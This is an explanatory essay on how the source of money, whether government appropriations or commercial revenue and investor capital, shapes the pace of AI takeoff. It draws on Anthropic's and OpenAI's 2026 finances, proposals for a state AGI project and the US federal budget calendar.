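# Government budgets or commercial revenue: how the source of money shapes AI takeoff

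## Why the source of money matters for AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being a useful assistant to having abilities far beyond any human's. Researchers also use the word for the speed of that change. Takeoff is fast if systems that help programmers in one year can outdo every human scientist two years later, and slow if the same change takes thirty years.

The speed of AI takeoff depends partly on how many chips developers can buy, which in turn depends on who pays for them. In 2026, a handful of private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems. They pay with revenue from AI products and with capital from investors, who expect that revenue to grow substantially. A government could instead use taxes and borrowing to pay for its own project or one shared with allies. Such a project would not need customers and might never release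 its systems. Government funding could speed up takeoff, slow it down, or mainly make it harder for outsiders to see.

### What the money buys

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run experiments on them and operate them. The compute used in a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, is about 4 × 10²⁶, or twenty times as many. Runs of this size need clusters, which are large groups of chips wired to work as one machine. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay on the future of AI, says that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from clusters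 costing $10 billion to clusters costing $1 trillion.

AI progress depends on training methods as well as chips. A better method achieves the same ability with fewer operations, so researchers multiply compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product effective compute. Aschenbrenner's outline of the essay gives a growth rate for each factor of about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than a tripling. At those rates, effective compute grows about tenfold every year. Money buys compute directly, while more efficient algorithms come from research, which itself uses a great deal of compute.

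It therefore matters what the chips are used for. Research compute is used for experiments, training and AI systems that do AI research. Customer compute runs AI systems for outside users, whether or not they pay. If a company uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to answer subscribers' questions this week and the other 40,000 to test a new training method, the 60,000 are its customer compute and the 40,000 are its research compute. The company can move chips between the two uses, but the money for next year's chips comes from serving subscribers.

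Public money, by contrast, comes through appropriations, which are laws by which a legislature permits a government body to commit public money to a stated purpose. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, depends on appropriations. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported that the foundation had about $8.8 billion in the 2025 and 2026 budgets, and that the president asked for only $4.0 billion for 2027. Congress decides how much the foundation actually gets.

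### Customers or a legislature

A company that stops selling soon loses the means to buy chips. A state project that sells nothing loses nothing until the next budget.

Suppose that both close their systems to the public. The company's subscribers stop paying within weeks. Its investors put in money because they expected sales to grow, so they now have a reason to withhold the next instalment. The company may be able to run on its cash reserves for a while, perhaps a long while if it has just raised capital, but each new order for chips becomes harder to finance. The state project keeps its funding and can now use for research any chips that had been serving the public. When the legislature next votes on that funding, legislators will base their decision on things other than sales, such as their fear of a foreign rival or their trust in the people running the project.

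A government appropriation makes a project depend on politics instead of customers, which doesn't make its funding steadier. The science foundation faced a request to cut its budget by more than half in one year, and few large companies lose half their customers that quickly.

The source of money matters when a project succeeds as well as when it fails. When a company's product becomes much more useful, its revenue can rise without a vote, and investors may provide more money before that revenue arrives. A state laboratory with the same breakthrough gets more money only if the legislature grants it. Not depending on customers therefore removes both a limit on growth and a source of it, and which effect is larger depends on how the legislature behaves.

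### Where the idea of a state project came from

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to "appropriate trillions for chips and power".

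He expects this to come about much as the American response to Covid did in the spring of 2020. In late February, officials were still playing down the virus. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of national output. With AI, he expects a few more large jumps in ability, then a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies, and then a sudden consensus in Washington. He presents this as a forecast rather than something he wants, although most of the chapter argues that private companies cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service and cannot be trusted to command what he regards as a weapon.

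In Aschenbrenner's account, the state steps in because of what the systems can do, and takes on the cost when it does. His prediction does not depend on private money running short. He also wrote that American business was preparing to invest trillions of dollars in the build-out. He has a financial stake in the build-out himself. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reported that he now runs a fund based on the essay's thesis, with more than $1.5 billion under management.

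Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's twelve members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which it sent to Congress on 19 November 2024. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

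The recommendation specifies two instruments but no sum. The first is broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. This would be a real change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2024), annual contracts are the default in American defence purchasing, and Congress permits multiyear ones for only a limited number of programmes. The second is a "DX" rating, which gives a defence programme's orders national priority with suppliers. The Commission borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, but its recommendation includes neither a merger of the companies nor secrecy.

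Two years later, the United States had not funded anything of the kind, as far as the public record shows. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's forecasts as of 21 May 2026, found most of the technical ones correct or on course. The political ones had fared worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. That act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts.

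The autumn of 2026 brought more political attention but no such project. In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under his intelligence director. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes it as a coordinating body with 120 days to report on questions including what role the federal government should play. In November the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still urging the state to seize the AI companies, making the case from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). The leading proposals in Congress on 4 December would constrain private developers rather than fund a public one. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists them as safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and a duty to keep a "kill switch". One senator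 wanted to ban superintelligence permanently.

The nearest thing to a national AI programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, which applies AI to scientific research. Its 278 projects share a little over $5 billion, or about $18 million each (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Berg and Ho valued the hardware for AI training in the United States at around $99 billion in mid-2025, so that $5 billion would have bought about a twentieth of it. The money is also not clearly a sign that the government is spending more, because on the day of the announcement the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

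This finding has limits. It covers only the United States, not China, the European Union or the Gulf states. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028. A secret project might also leave little trace in the public record. As he points out, neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project.

### Who pays, how many projects, and who gets to see the results

Much of the argument about state projects goes wrong because people name a historical project instead of describing the one they mean. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, complains in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the field lacks a shared vocabulary and that people switch between a Manhattan Project, an Apollo Project and a CERN for AI. Governments paid for all three originals, but the Manhattan Project was secret, Apollo's moon landings were broadcast live, and CERN, the European physics laboratory,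 publishes its results.

A name like "AI Manhattan Project" can refer to at least three separate changes. Taxpayers may replace customers and investors as the source of money, rival developers may merge into one project, and the results may become secret. Berg and Ho are more careful than most to separate such changes. Their definition of an AI Manhattan Project lists government initiative, consolidation of private compute and spending on a historic scale as distinct features, and they deliberately leave the degree of secrecy open.

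The Genesis Mission is publicly funded but neither centralized nor secret. Its money goes to hundreds of separate teams, and at least one grantee, the Yale biologist Farren Isaacs, discussed his work on national radio (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). Public funding does not require public ownership either. Aschenbrenner thinks the most likely arrangement resembles the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which stay private while the state buys what they make. Government control is a separate variable, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats it as a matter of degree, with a single project under direct government command at the far end.

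Two or three frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, could merge without public money. If competition law allowed it, they could pool their chips in a joint venture and keep funding themselves from subscriptions. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. A merged project need not be secret either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that leans against merger, describes a version in which many companies adapt the single project's models and compete to sell access to them.

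Private companies already keep secrets without having merged. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that they had stopped publishing their most important algorithms. A company can also sell access to a model while guarding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Forethought observes that a government could impose strict security on several competing companies. Private security may be poor at present. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing weights and so has more extensive access to American frontier models than the American government has. The source of money most directly affects a separate decision, which is whether to withhold a system from all outside users.

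The effects of funding source and merger are easy to confuse. Forethought argues that competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, and that a single project would lack this incentive. Losing that incentive is an effect of merger. A merged company funded by sales has no rivals but still needs revenue, so it will keep selling, perhaps later and at higher prices. Rival contractors funded by the state compete hard for a government agency's approval, and one of them can win without ever offering a product to the public.

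State money therefore removes a reason to release AI systems, but it doesn't create a reason to withhold them. The reason to withhold them most often comes from national security, and it may not last. Aschenbrenner expects military uses to come first and civilian products to follow once "the initial peril has passed", much as Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

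## How revenue and investor capital become compute

In the commercial loop, a better model brings a private AI company more revenue and investor capital, which the company spends on compute for the next model. Some steps in the loop take days and others take years, and the slow ones determine how far ahead the company has to bet.

### One lap of the loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest company to trace through the loop. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and the press has examined it closely.

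The cycle begins with a more capable model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, reached a critical threshold around that time. Businesses adopted them within months. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

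Adoption turns into revenue almost immediately when customers pay for what they use. Anthropic charges most of its business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a programmer who uses Claude more this week adds to this month's sales. OpenAI depends more on consumers, and much of their use earns nothing directly. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

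Raising money from investors can take months. Anthropic closed a private round of $65 billion in late May. It said in a statement published by GIC, one of the round's lead investors, that part of the money would go to expanding compute. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, and its shares began trading five and a half months later, on 19 November. The initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that was for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

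Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the delivery dates in its contracts vary widely. A data centre that already exists can provide capacity within months. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent one from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and it expects the full capacity in December. The longest wait is for chips that have not been made yet. The first AMD chips are due in 2027, and deliveries of some Google-designed chips run from 2028 to 2031.

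Installing chips has become the quick step. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that going from delivery to first revenue took about three months, and by the end of that year it said weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The step from working chips to a better model is the hardest to time. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers.

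Together these delays make each cycle last roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Every frontier lab orders its next chips sooner than that, while customers are still deciding whether to use the current model. On Anthropic's schedule, chips that served customers in the second quarter of 2026 were ordered between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the whole first half of 2025, compared with $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue at the time of the order could not have paid for the chips, so the company needed backers who expected that revenue to grow.

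### Earned money and expected money

A simple equation separates the two sources. Let S be a company's spending on compute in a year, R its revenue, a the share of that revenue it spends on compute, and K the outside capital, from shareholders and lenders, that it spends on compute. Then

S = aR + K

The first term is money that customers have already paid. The second comes from people who expect customers to pay later.

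The best public figure for OpenAI's S in 2026 is its planned spending. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, three times what it spent in 2025. R has to be estimated from quarterly figures. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second. That loss was 150% of revenue, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion.

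The estimates for the other two quarters are rougher. Epoch AI's run rates suggest revenue of just under $6 billion in the first quarter. For the fourth, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, which is about $12.5 billion a quarter. That brings the total for the year to about $35 billion.

OpenAI doesn't publish a. The table works out K under three assumptions.

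| Assumption | a | Paid from revenue (aR) | Paid from outside capital (K) | K as a share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar of revenue goes to compute | 1.00 | $35bn | $15bn | 30% |
| Revenue covers compute to the same degree as OpenAI's other costs | 0.63 | $22bn | $28bn | 56% |
| OpenAI spends the same share of revenue on compute as Anthropic did in early 2026 | 0.55 | $19bn | $31bn | 62% |

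The first row is a minimum, since OpenAI also has to pay its staff. The second uses the company's own results for the second and third quarters, when revenue of $16.7 billion covered 44% of its operating costs of about $37.7 billion. The third uses Anthropic's ratio of compute costs to revenue, which The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts at 55% for the first half of the year. Outside capital probably pays for more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2026. All three rows depend on the $50 billion figure, which is a stated intention rather than an audited cost.

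Even the revenue term was partly a forecast when OpenAI made its plans. Its run rate was about $21 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye. If sales had stopped growing in January, OpenAI would have taken in $21 billion that year, and investors would have had to supply at least $29 billion of the $50 billion.

OpenAI has found investors so far. Your AI Reference (2026), an unsigned website, puts OpenAI's March round at $122 billion. The Russian trade site Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that the company raised another $11 billion in November. If compute spending and revenue both tripled in 2027 and a stayed at 0.63, K would also triple, to about $84 billion. Two years of compute would then use up nearly the whole March round before OpenAI had covered any other loss.

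OpenAI's cash burn, the rate at which it spends down its cash, is less clear than its losses. Its adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares and isn't the same as cash spent, as the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. A company can record a cost in one quarter and pay it in another.

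Anthropic shows how quickly K can shrink. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on compute and earned $1.16 billion in revenue, so investors paid for at least half of the compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in that period, so customers paid for all of its compute.

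Anthropic's operating loss for the nine months to September was $1.26 billion, far smaller than the $104 billion net loss in the headlines. Boran explains in *Anthropic's guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much* that $94.3 billion of the net loss came from one accounting rule. Some investors lent Anthropic money that will turn into shares. As the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it owes them, and the rule treats the increase as a loss.

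Even if customers cover Anthropic's current bills, investors' money backs its future ones. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the payments run to 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic's revenue would come to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in that year.

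Those commitments also raise money that the equation doesn't capture. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the tenant's promise to pay allows the owners of data centres to finance them. A lab with a large bank balance and fast-growing sales is a credible tenant, so other companies borrow and build on its behalf. K measures cash spent in one year, so it understates how much of the build-out depends on expectations.

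### How fast revenue has grown

The most useful single series is Epoch AI's estimate of the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (You and Bye). The estimates are $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. The run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew three and a half times in under eight months. Combining the two companies avoids counting the customers Anthropic took from OpenAI as growth.

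OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, however. When a business buys access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, the cloud company keeps a fee. OpenAI counts only the part it receives as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price and records the fee as a cost. This matters because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that sum from revenue of $16.3 billion would make Anthropic's revenue about a sixth smaller on OpenAI's method, but wouldn't change the trend.

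Run rates can also mislead, because companies choose which recent weeks to scale up to a full year, and the results reach the public mostly through leaks. Landymore reports that the $50 billion run rate OpenAI gave in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before. Anthropic's figures have held up better. Its reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July is consistent with the $17 billion it booked for the third quarter.

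Anthropic's prospectus reports booked revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. These figures are more reliable than anything OpenAI has released, because American rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited. The third-quarter results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, about twice what it earned during the year. When sales rise that fast, the run rate reflects the current level of sales but overstates the revenue a company has had available to spend over the year.

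Together the two companies booked about $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third. Revenue grew 47% in three months, a pace that would multiply it almost fivefold in a year. Growth was faster earlier in 2026, when You and Bye's series was on pace to multiply 7.5-fold in a year. Anthropic accounts for all of the slowdown, because its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), while OpenAI's sales grew by about 50%.

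### How much of the world's compute is left to take

A lab with fast-growing revenue can add compute quickly only if somebody has compute to sell, and at the end of 2025 there was plenty. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then (one is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI had around 1.7 million and Anthropic probably a little over a million, which together made up 15 to 20% of the compute in operation.

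Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The OpenAI estimate is fairly solid because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and computing capacity can be calculated from that figure using the chips' specifications. Much less is public about Anthropic. The world total depends on how long chips sit in warehouses. If they wait two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was larger.

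OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's has grown about threefold. A lab can outgrow the industry by outbidding other users for existing chips. For example, Anthropic's deal with xAI moved the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s from a lab with fewer customers to one that couldn't keep up with demand, without adding to the world's stock of chips.

This can't go on for long. Suppose the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is

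20% × (4/3)^t

At this rate, the labs' share of the world's AI compute would double in about two and a half years, reach 80% in just under five, and reach 100% before the end of the sixth year. It will not reach 100%, because companies also run AI for advertising, video and scientific work and will pay to keep doing so. Competition for chips is already raising prices. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Other labs are also taking up the remaining compute. With Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI included, the five leading labs already had nearly half of the world's compute, so their combined share can double only about once more.

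Once the headroom is gone, a lab's compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speedup, it still expects progress to continue, because even constant spending adds chips every year, the chips get better, and researchers can find more efficient algorithms. But the labs would no longer be small compared with the market they buy from, which is the advantage the commercial loop has had since 2023.

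### Where the loop breaks

The most obvious danger is buying compute too early. Hindustan Times quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in a podcast in early 2026 that if he misjudged the timing of growth by a year, or if growth was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

An invented example shows why the margin is so thin. A company earns $10 billion a year, expects ten times as much next year, and orders $60 billion of compute. If revenue reaches $100 billion, it can pay the bill and have $40 billion left for everything else. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, it can't pay for the compute even by spending every dollar it earns. Fivefold growth would still be among the fastest in the history of business, but it would be disastrous here because the company ordered so much compute.

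Investors could cover the missing $10 billion, but disappointing sales give them a reason to hold back, much as a halt in sales would. R and K in the equation are therefore likely to fall together, and only a large cash reserve offers real protection. At the end of September, before the share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay the coming year's commitments twice over.

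Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to come, less than two months' revenue at its third-quarter pace. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum commitments.

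Anthropic's compute commitments are more flexible than their totals suggest, mainly because of one deal. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The xAI deal accounts for about $37 billion of that, and Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice from the spring of 2027. Anthropic could therefore cut more than a third of the yearly cost fairly quickly if demand fell short. But xAI can also cancel, and would have most reason to do so when chips were scarce and Anthropic needed them. Almost all the other big contracts bind Anthropic unless the supplier fails to deliver.

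Debt makes it more dangerous for revenue to arrive late, because lenders are owed money on fixed dates, while disappointed shareholders can only sell or wait. Much of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips is not in its own name. In a deal called Big Sky, a company created for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips, which it rents to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, backs most of the debt and would have to cover that part if Anthropic stopped paying rent. In October, Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion. The cost of borrowing can also change. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that higher borrowing costs and unease about debt-funded spending had set off a worldwide sell-off of AI shares by the time Anthropic filed.

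Big Sky is also an example of suppliers financing their customers, which critics call circular dealing. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of stock at the time of the share sale. All three sell Anthropic computing power or the chips that provide it, so some of their money returns to them as sales.

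The amounts suggest that suppliers' investments in Anthropic fund some of its spending with them, but not most of it. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. Even if both companies invest everything they have pledged, Amazon's total investment will equal 30% of Anthropic's commitment to it, and Google's will equal 38%. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. The more serious problem is that the suppliers depend on the same demand as the lab. If businesses lose interest in AI, Amazon's cloud sales and the value of its stake in Anthropic will fall together, leaving Amazon least able to help when Anthropic needs it.

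A loop can also weaken while demand is booming, if each dollar of compute earns less. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third. The last figure comes from a report by the brokerage Ashika, summarised in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). Anthropic had run short of capacity and spent about $5 billion, around half of its compute bill for the quarter, on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long ones. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by $600 million, Nolan reports, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

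The loss overstates the damage because it includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, which was larger than the loss itself. OpenAI's margin improved over the same months, though it was still very poor. Even so, Anthropic's third quarter shows that a lab that orders too little pays more for chips at short notice when demand turns out high. Amodei warns about ordering too much, and a lab has to decide how much to order more than a year before it knows what demand will be.

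Ashika puts the break-even point at $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue for each dollar of committed compute. To break even on the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, Anthropic would need revenue of $85 billion to $88 billion, which is 25 to 30% above its current pace. Its revenue grew by more than that in the last quarter alone, so the coming year looks manageable. The later years are harder to judge. About $452 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and EconoTimes reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely compute payments outside the stated total.

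### What investors must believe

Investment on this scale makes sense only if the people responsible expect a great deal from AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres that the labs rent. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to work out what these firms would have to believe about AI for their capital expenditure to break even.

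Their model gives the stock of equipment a firm wants. If C is that stock and z is the productivity of the AI sector, then

C = z × (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

Here α is capital's share of output, r is the return investors require, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, and Ω is a factor that grows with the chance of another leap in productivity. When AI suddenly becomes more useful, z jumps and the other terms can stay the same, so the firm wants proportionally more equipment. Investment surges until the firm's stock of equipment catches up.

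Wachter and Wachter then use the five firms' spending to infer how much AI must raise productivity. The firms spent $155 billion in 2022, and the paper's forecast for 2027 is seven times that. To justify this increase, AI must make the sector about 2.7 times as productive. That jump would add a total of about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. If further jumps of the same size are possible, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years, the total ranges from 5 to 58 points. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated from the tasks AI could take over that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

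The gap between those numbers is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because the calculation assumes that the firms are investing sensibly and then works out what would make that true. If they are spending because each fears being left behind by the others, the figures are weaker evidence about productivity. The 2027 total is also the paper's own estimate, as no company had given formal guidance for that year. The five firms can also draw on profits from advertising, retail and software, so they can keep investing on a mistaken view of AI for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI could.

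Investors' beliefs can also change faster than anyone can build a data centre. In October some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its finances. On 19 November, its first day of trading, the market valued it at around $2 trillion again.

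## How an appropriation becomes compute

Congress rarely changes its funding decisions as quickly as Anthropic's investors did. An American agency that wants a large AI cluster usually waits more than a year for permission to spend before it can order chips.

### From request to running chips

Federal agencies start planning their budgets about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. The White House budget office negotiates the figures with them, and the president normally sends the resulting budget to Congress in February. This budget commits no money, and *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022) describes it as a statement of the president's policy priorities.

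Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorisation sets up a programme and often caps its cost, while an appropriation supplies the money. Congress can therefore authorise a national computing centre without funding it.

An appropriation allows an agency to take on an obligation, a binding promise to pay that is usually a signed contract. The Treasury's payment, called an outlay, may come much later. A headline about $30 billion for AI could therefore refer to a request, an appropriation, a contract or a payment, and these can be years apart.

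| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Agency and White House agree on a figure | 10 months |
| Authorisation and appropriation | Congress permits the programme and commits the money | 8 months if on time, about 12 if late |
| Obligation | Agency invites bids, negotiates and signs a contract | 6 to 12 months for a large purchase, sometimes years |
| Delivery | Supplier installs chips, buildings and power | 12 to 18 months at the pace of Anthropic's orders |
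| Outlay | Treasury pays the supplier | As the work arrives |

With a late appropriation, these times add up to 40 to 52 months, compared with 18 to 30 months for one cycle of the commercial loop. The contract and delivery times are assumptions, and a secure site built from scratch could take longer. An agency that already has a contract with a cloud company could be much faster, because it would mostly be waiting for Congress and could rent working chips as soon as the money came through.

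Appropriated money can also fail to reach a contractor. In a "pocket rescission", the White House asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the authority to spend it expires before Congress has to respond. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the law firm Akin expects the Democrats who will soon lead the appropriations committees to demand limits on the practice.

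### What happens when the budget is late

If Congress has not finished the budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly last year's rate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress has needed at least one in 46 of the 49 fiscal years since 1977. Between 1998 and 2025, some agencies waited an average of 118 days for their final budget. In four years since 2007, most or all of the government ran on a stopgap until the following October. If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, agencies that depend on the missing money generally have to shut down.

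A stopgap usually pays each account its previous annual sum multiplied by the share of the year that the law covers. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them, had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The stopgap in force in late 2026 covers 72 days, so the standard formula gives the group about

$225.9 million × 72/365 ≈ $45 million

The administration had requested $54.6 billion for the full year. A company with that much additional demand for its product could at least start borrowing.

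Stopgaps also bar "new starts", meaning projects that had no funding the year before. This can do more harm than the frozen rate. Before fiscal 2018, the Defense Department identified about 75 weapons programmes that the ban would delay. A public AI project is most exposed in its first year, because a data centre that has only been proposed in the president's budget request has no earlier funding to continue.

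Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, into a stopgap funding bill. In November 2026 the White House sent Congress a list of them for a stopgap that would run to 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and over $20 billion for submarines. None of the exceptions it describes would pay for AI computing.

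### Ways around the annual calendar

Congress can make money available for more than one year. The Pentagon generally has one year to commit its operating funds, two years for research funds and three for most procurement. "No-year" money stays available until the agency has used it. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency under a stopgap can sometimes use leftover money of this kind to start something new.

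Congress can still take back no-year money. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps civilian agencies replace old computer systems, received $100 million in 2018, $25 million in each of the next three years, and an extra $1 billion from the pandemic relief law of 2021. Congress added $50 million in 2023 and cancelled $100 million in 2024. These swings hardly matched changes in the need to replace old computers. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* summarises these figures from a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

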